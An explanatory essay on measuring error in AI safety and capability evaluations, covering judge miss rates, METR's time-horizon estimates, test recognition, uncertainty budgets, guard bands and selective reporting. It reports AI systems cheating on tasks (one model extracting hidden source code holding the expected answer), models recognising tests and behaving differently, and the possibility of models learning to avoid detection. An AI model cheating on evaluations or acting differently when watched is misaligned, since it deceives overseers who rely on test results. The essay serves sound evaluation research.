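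Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects a fraction d of them and misses the rest at random, the bound becomes 3/(nd). For 300 trials, a judge that detects 40% of failures raises the bound from 1% to 2.5%. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, the test puts no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

In Zhang's data, the judge found no harmful responses among roughly 400 from MiniMax M2 under one set of instructions, which gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the rate of harmful responses. Under two other sets, the same judge marked 4.2% of the same responses as harmful, more than five times the bound. Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

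Checking for missed failures is slow. An evaluator can read every response the judge flags, because there are few, but she can only sample the rest. If she reads 300 random unflagged responses and finds none harmful, then by the same formula up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful. To support a claim that at most one in 10,000 is harmful, she would have to read about 30,000, or use a second method that is better at finding likely failures.

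### What counts as success when a model cheats

Scoring rules can change a result by much more than its error bar. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

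| Treatment of cheating runs | What the result estimates | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Success within the rules | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | Success in the runs without cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | A passing mark by any means | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An agent's success rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 35 fail and 25 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the evaluator drops those attempts and 65% if cheating counts as success. These rates measure different things, so they would be just as far apart with 10,000 attempts in the same proportions. A standard error is calculated under one scoring rule, so it doesn't include the effect of changing the rule.

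METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may understate what the model can do, since it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids that penalty, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes would help someone judge whether an agent can break out of restrictions, but it would be of little use in judging whether the agent can do a week of software engineering.

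Detecting cheating also adds ordinary measurement error. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs. Any cheating they miss counts as success under all three rules. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It judged the model's abilities partly from OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

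### The curve behind a time horizon

Statistical choices also affect the time horizon, even when the scoring rule stays the same. METR fits a curve to each model's results,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Until March 2026, METR's software also applied a penalty to large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. In a note that month, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

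A shallow curve gives strong models longer horizons. These models succeed more than half the time on most of the tasks, so the curve has to extend to much longer tasks before it falls to 50%. Suppose a model solves 73% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 10.8 hours if the slope is 1, and 13.9 hours if the slope is 0.8 and the curve passes through the same point.

The same dependence on slope can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to 9 hours when METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, because a model that never fails easy tasks gets a steeper curve. Fitting other reasonable curves gave recent models horizons up to 35% shorter.

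Errors in the human working times may inflate the figures too. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

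The penalty was a mistake, and METR corrected it without changing what the time horizon is meant to measure. Which curve to use for estimating that same quantity is uncertain, but longer tasks with measured human times would reduce the uncertainty. Most of the alternatives METR tried give estimates within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on the rule for cheating, and better data would not show which rule to use.

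### When a model recognises the test

Estimating real-world behaviour from a test always requires assuming that the model would act the same way on the same task outside the test. This assumption fails if the model detects the test and behaves differently. The test conditions are then no longer a random sample of real-world conditions, because the test itself affects the result.

Suppose a model recognises a share q of test tasks, and fails at rate a on tasks it recognises and rate b on the others. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is b, but the test measures

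qa + (1 − q)b.

If a model recognises 80% of tasks as tests (q), and fails 0.1% of those (a) and 2% of the rest (b), the test gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, a quarter of the true 2%. Recognition also affects results with no failures. If a model passes all 300 tasks but recognises 240 of them and always behaves well on those, only the other 60 provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%.

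Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. In the joint test of agents, one task asked the agent to invent an identity and submit an application for a US social security number. The agent complied, but described the task as an exercise and warned that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have refused if it had treated the application as real. Seah and colleagues found at least two English cases of apparent test awareness for one agent and five for the other, or about 1% and 3% of the tasks. They attribute many of these cases to unrealistic tools.

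Those counts are minimums, since an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. The institutes did not count cases in the other eight languages, and the counts don't show whether recognition changed what the agents did. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but does not report how often this happened or estimate how much it affected the model's results.

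METR's post also explains why an improvement could be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, which METR found reassuring because it suggests OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaves much less in tests, it may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says pre-release tests cannot distinguish these explanations without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

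Evaluators could measure part of the effect by writing two versions of each task that differ only in how artificial they look, assigning them at random and comparing the failure rates. A difference would show that the cues matter and roughly how much. If the rates were similar, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

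## How should a report separate known from unknown error?

An evaluator can give each kind of error its own line in the report and state where every figure came from. Readers can then tell which errors she measured, which she guessed and which she never looked for. A score with a single interval doesn't let them distinguish these. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI agent can break into computer networks, and the agent's developer has promised extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 20%. The agent gets one attempt at each of 567 independent tasks and succeeds on 85, or 15%.

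### A report in seven lines

In the invented report below, "measured" means the evaluator estimated the figure from her own data, "borrowed" means she took it from another study or another model, and "judged" means it is her opinion.

| Line | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and fixed conditions | Average success within the rules, over tasks like these and over the judges and harnesses that competent people might use. Fixed: English, two million tokens per attempt | Chosen before the test |
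| 2. Score | 15.0% | Measured |
| 3. Known random error | Tasks and runs: 1.5 points | Measured |
| | Judge: 1.0 | Measured in a pilot |
| | Harness: 2.0 | Borrowed from a similar benchmark |
| | Combined: 2.7 | Calculated |
| 4. Systematic effects corrected | Parser rejected five valid solutions: +0.9 points, already in the score. Uncertainty left: 0.1 | Correction measured, remainder judged |
| 5. Sensitivity to defensible choices | 12 cheating attempts counted as successes: 17.1%. Left out: 15.3% | Measured |
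| 6. Excess spread in independent repeats | 3.0 points (95% interval 0 to 11.2) | Borrowed from the agent's previous version |
| 7. Suspected sources not tested | Agent may recognise the test (true rate higher). Tasks may be in its training data (true rate lower) | Direction judged, size unknown |

The target determines which errors belong in the report. This developer is worried about attackers, who will build their own harnesses, so the evaluator treats her one harness as a draw from many. If the promise covered only the developer's own product, the evaluator would leave out the 2.0 points for the harness.

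The three random errors are independent, so their variances add:

√(1.5² + 1.0² + 2.0²) = √7.25 = 2.7 points.

Separate entries show that the harness accounts for more than half of the known variance. A reader who saw only the 2.7 might ask for more tasks, which would do little good.

Readers who don't trust the correction can use the fourth line to undo it. Without the five solutions that the parser rejected, the score would have been 80 out of 567, or 14.1%. The evaluator also allows 0.1 points for mistakes in her own re-marking, too little to change the combined figure.

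Cheating gets its own line because the evaluator chose how to score it, and no number of extra tasks would settle that choice.

For the sixth line she uses older data. Five teams had tested the agent's previous version, each with new tasks, a new judge and a new harness, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Known error predicts 2.7, which leaves

√(4.0² − 2.7²) = 3.0 points

unexplained, or 55% of the variance. She applies this figure to the new agent on the assumption that the method's errors have not changed. The subtraction also requires the repeats to vary everything that the known error allows for. Had all five teams shared a harness, known error would have predicted a spread of only 1.8 points, and subtracting 2.7 would have hidden some of the excess.

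Five repeats are too few to establish that the excess exists. If the errors are roughly normal, the true standard deviation could be from 2.4 to 11.5 points. That range includes the 2.7 points expected from known error, so the excess may be zero. Even if there were no other sources of error, five repeats would have a standard deviation of 4.0 or more about 7% of the time. The evaluator therefore reports an interval from 0 to 11.2 beside her estimate of 3.0 for the excess.

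The borrowed harness figure could also be wrong. If the true harness effect were 3.5 points instead of 2.0, the known error would be 3.9 points and almost nothing would remain unexplained. Readers can only spot this possibility if the report marks the 2.0 as borrowed.

### Does the agent pass?

The developer's threshold is 20%, so the evaluator calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors:

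- on known error alone, 15 + 1.645 × 2.7 = 19.4%;
- on known and unexplained error together, 15 + 1.645 × 4.0 = 21.6%.

The agent passes on the bound for known error, 19.4%, and fails on the bound for total error, 21.6%. The second bound is slightly too low because it treats 4.0 as exact. Allowing for the five repeats behind that figure raises the multiplier to 2.13 and the bound to 23.5%. An evaluator should publish the bounds on both known and total error, because neither alone shows readers that the verdict depends on a poorly measured excess.

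Engineers meet the same problem in conformity testing, where they check a product against a legal or contractual limit. They often set a stricter limit for the measured value than for the true one, and call the margin between the two a guard band. JCGM 106, an international guide from 2012, explains how to choose the band's width. For a 5% risk of passing a product that is exactly at the limit, the width is 1.645 standard errors. The table applies this to the agent, assuming that the true standard deviation of a score is 4.0 points.

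| Guard band | Scores that pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% | Chance of failing if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 20% | 50% | Under 1% |
| 4.4 points, from known error | Up to 15.6% | 13% | 8% |
| 6.6 points, from total error | Up to 13.4% | 5% | 20% |

A guard band based only on known error more than doubles the intended 5% risk. The wider band brings the risk back to 5%, but it would fail one in five agents with a true rate of 10%. The right width therefore depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous agent than to hold back a safe one. That can't be decided statistically, so whoever sets the threshold should also set the acceptable risk.

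A common worry is that developers will use wide intervals to dismiss bad results. Suppose the agent had scored 22%. The lower bound on total error would be 15.4%, and the developer could say that nobody had shown the rate to be above 20%. Some conformity rules do put the guard band on the other side of the limit, so that an inspector has to prove a violation. More uncertainty helps the developer under such a rule, but makes it harder to comply with a rule that requires the developer to show the rate is below 20%. Before anyone sees a score, the promise should state who bears the burden of proof.

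Placing the burden on the developer has a drawback too, since it rewards anyone who can make the error look small.

### One combined figure or several?

The GUM, the metrology guide on which chemists base their uncertainty budgets, has laboratories combine the uncertainty from every effect into one figure. The Analytical Methods Committee explains in *Dark uncertainty* that the guide allows two ways of estimating the size of each effect. Type A evaluations use statistics on repeated observations, and Type B evaluations use anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or professional judgement. The committee recalls that treating both types identically, and treating random and systematic effects alike, was a radical idea when the GUM appeared.

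For independent effects, the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …),

where each u with a subscript is the standard deviation of one effect and each c is how far the result moves when that effect changes by one unit. A laboratory usually multiplies u by 2 to get an interval with roughly 95% coverage. On this scheme the evaluator would report 15.0% ± 5.4. The GUM also tells laboratories to list the components and explain how they evaluated each, but someone who copies the result into a summary usually takes only the final figure.

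Type B evaluation partly answers the objection that nobody can put a number on unknown error. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the agent recognised some tasks as tests and held back, which lowered its score by 0 to 3 points. If she considers every value in that range equally likely, the average effect is 1.5 points and its standard deviation is 3/√12, or 0.9. Under the GUM, she would add 1.5 points to the score and include the 0.9 in the uncertainty. This gives a score of 16.5% with a standard error of 2.8, and raises the upper bound on known error from 19.4% to 21.2%.

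The guessed range of 0 to 3 has now changed the verdict. It may be a sensible reading of the transcripts, or the evaluator may have chosen it because it felt cautious. Either way, a reader should be able to remove it, so it belongs in a separate calculation marked "judged". If she has no basis for a range, she can instead report how large a hidden bias would reverse the result, without claiming to know the bias's actual size. Here a bias of 0.6 points would be enough, because the known-error bound is 0.6 points below the threshold.

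Neither method covers an effect that nobody has thought of. Comparing results with other laboratories may reveal one, but a standard GUM budget has no entry for anything found this way.

Particle physicists usually state statistical and systematic errors separately. In 2015, the two teams that had discovered the Higgs boson at CERN jointly reported its mass as 125.09 ± 0.21 (statistical) ± 0.11 (systematic) GeV. Recording more collisions shrinks the statistical error but may not shrink the systematic error, which comes from sources such as detector calibration. In the same style, the evaluator would write 15.0% ± 1.5 (tasks and runs) ± 2.2 (judge and harness).

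A published systematic error covers effects that the physicists thought of and sized, so "statistical and systematic" does not mean "known and unknown". In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 and a systematic error of 7.4. The combined error was 10.1, which put the result six standard errors from zero. Physicists normally ask for five before they claim a discovery, partly as a margin against mistakes in the error budget. The main cause of the apparent early arrival turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which was in neither error figure. ICARUS, a second experiment in the same laboratory, had meanwhile timed neutrinos from the same source and found that they travelled no faster than light.

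Physics has a convention for reporting disagreement between experiments. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, averages the available measurements of each quantity. If the measurements scatter more than their errors can explain, the group usually multiplies the error of the average by a scale factor (the Birge ratio) and prints the factor beside the result. Readers can then see roughly how much the experiments disagree. The sixth line of the evaluator's report serves the same purpose, although it adds variance instead of multiplying the error.

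### What current guidance for AI tests requires

Evaluators of AI systems have several sets of guidance, most of them voluntary. The most detailed on statistics is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. NIST announced it as an initial public draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until the end of March. In July the international network of government testers was still basing its own guidance on that draft. NIST has since opened a further draft for comment until February 2027, on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what its users can do. It announced this draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

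Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft identifies two additive sources of variance, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also quotes the draft's warning that an analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, and that "variations in these factors may introduce random or systematic variations". An evaluator could follow this guidance by reporting the 1.5 points for tasks and runs and adding a sentence about harnesses. Her upper bound would then be 17.5%, and the reader would have to guess how much harnesses affect the score.

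Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to measure such factors, not just mention them. They suggest rewording prompts, reordering the fields in data files and simulating faults such as timeouts. They tested 14 AI models over more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. They argue that a report should include the variance on each task as well as the average. Two agents that both succeed 85% of the time pose different problems if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

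Their comment also shows why a report may need to list a correction separately for each measure. Some answers in Tau-bench, the customer-service test, were marked wrongly, so an agent that had solved an affected task and was confident of its answer looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better on measures of how well it predicts its own failures. They warn that such faults can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

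Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover the interpretation of results, so it sets no rule for unexplained error. It does require evaluators who adjust their prompts or marking rules during a test to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which helps in finding such error. Evaluators should also check automatic marking against human marking on a representative sample. The guidance notes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

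STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers AI developers' tests for chemical and biological dangers. It asks for a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative test conditions where the developer has them. This information would fill much of the third and fifth lines of the invented report. But a developer could meet the request for a measure of uncertainty with an interval that covers only variation between reruns. Even a detailed account of one laboratory's test also can't show how much another laboratory's score would differ.

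Evaluation Cards, the reporting system from Reuel and colleagues, comes closest to having a line for excess spread. It flags a result when different organisations' scores differ by more than 5%, regardless of their standard errors. It also traces every score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric, which prevents some false disagreements, since two scores labelled "MATH" may come from different sets of problems.

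### The reward for a small error bar

An evaluator who fills in all seven lines may lose business to one who doesn't. Suppose a competitor tests the same agent and also gets 15%, but has never looked at harnesses or run independent repeats. His known error is 1.8 points and his upper bound is 18.0%, while the first evaluator's upper bound is 21.6%. He can offer the developer a more reassuring result after doing less work.

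Chemists have the same trouble, since customers tend to prefer the laboratory that states the smallest uncertainty. *Dark uncertainty* recommends that laboratories urge customers to demand an uncertainty statement from every bidder and then check that the work meets it, though it calls educating customers "a formidable task".

Requiring the same lines in every AI test report would remove part of the competitor's advantage. He would have to write "harness: not tested" and "independent repeats: none", and readers would no longer mistake the missing 2.0 points for zero. Customers could also record how well each evaluator's intervals match independent results. If his standard error of 1.8 points covered every source of error, an independent evaluator with the same standard error would get a score more than 5.0 points from his only one time in 20. If gaps that large kept occurring one time in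 four, his customers would have reason to trust his intervals less.

Voluntary forms alone probably won't achieve this. Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results included basic settings such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields and developers filled in none. A regulator or large customer that refused incomplete reports would have more effect than another template.

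A developer can also make a score look better by running several tests and publishing the one it likes best. If K scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of them is expected to beat that average by

m(K) × σ,

where m(K) is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

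Suppose the developer tries several harnesses, each on a new set of 567 tasks, with the same judge throughout. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5 points. Real differences between harnesses account for 64% of the variance, and chance variation in tasks and runs accounts for the rest. In a retest on new tasks, the winning harness would on average keep only 64% of its lead.

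| Harnesses tried | Expected lead of the best result | Lead expected on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 2.5 |
| 27 | 5.0 points | 3.2 |

(The last row matches the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta tested privately, though those were different models rather than harnesses.)

How much of the lead counts as error depends on the target. If the target is the best an agent can do, the developer is right to look for the best harness, and only the part of the lead that would vanish on a retest is error. If the target is average performance across harnesses, the whole lead is error. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer a low score. An agent with an average success rate of 19% would score about 15% if the developer published the lowest of ten results, and it would pass even with a guard band based on known error.

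The standard error of the published run does not show any of this, because it covers only one of the ten tests. The report should therefore state how many configurations the developer tried and their average score. The change log that the international network recommends would supply both. A developer that wants credit for the best harness should choose that harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

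Averaging over several judges and prompts leaves less room for selection. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, designs chosen with the help of a pilot reduced the possible range of such gaming by about 43%. In a study he cites of research that used language models to label data, changing the model or prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses tested, and someone choosing the configuration to mislead could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

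### Paying for repeats

Five independent tests cost about five times as much as one, and more if each team has to build a harness. The international network lists cost control among its design principles and says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

Adding a few prompts and judges can achieve much of the possible reduction in standard error. Messing projected the cost and standard error of 360 designs for the AILuminate safety benchmark, starting from 141 items with one prompt and one judge. Using fewer items and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Using three prompts and three judges would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the standard error by only another 5%. These projections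 cover known sources of error. To find error that those sources don't explain, other people need to repeat the evaluation and make their own choices about how to run it.

Detecting unexplained error also takes more repeats than most budgets allow. If the excess of 3.0 points is real, five repeats have only a 37% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The evaluator would need about 20 repeats for an 80% chance.

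Repeating the test more times with fewer tasks is more efficient if the agent's attempts are the main cost. Twenty tests of 142 tasks use about as many attempts as five tests of 567. With a quarter of the tasks, the error from tasks and runs in each test doubles to 3.0 points, so the excess is harder to see in any one score. But there are four times as many scores, and the chance of detecting the excess rises from 37% to 49%. The advantage disappears if building each new harness costs more than running its attempts.

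*Dark uncertainty* recommends weighing the expense of measurement against the cost of a wrong decision. The total to minimise is the price of the measurement plus the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. Suppose a full test costs $20,000 and wrongly holding back a safe agent costs its developer $2 million. With one test and the 6.6-point guard band, an agent with a true rate of 10% fails 20% of the time, at an expected cost of about $400,000. Averaging five tests costs $80,000 more, but if the standard deviation really is 4.0, the guard band shrinks to 2.9 points and that agent almost never fails.

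Repeating the test on the new agent would also make its score more precise, which repeats on the previous version can't do. Suppose five full tests of the new agent average 15% and again have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The standard error of their average is 4.0/√5, or 1.8 points. With the multiplier of 2.13 for five results, the upper bound is 18.8%. The agent would pass even with the unexplained error included, unless all five teams shared a bias of more than 1.2 points in its favour.
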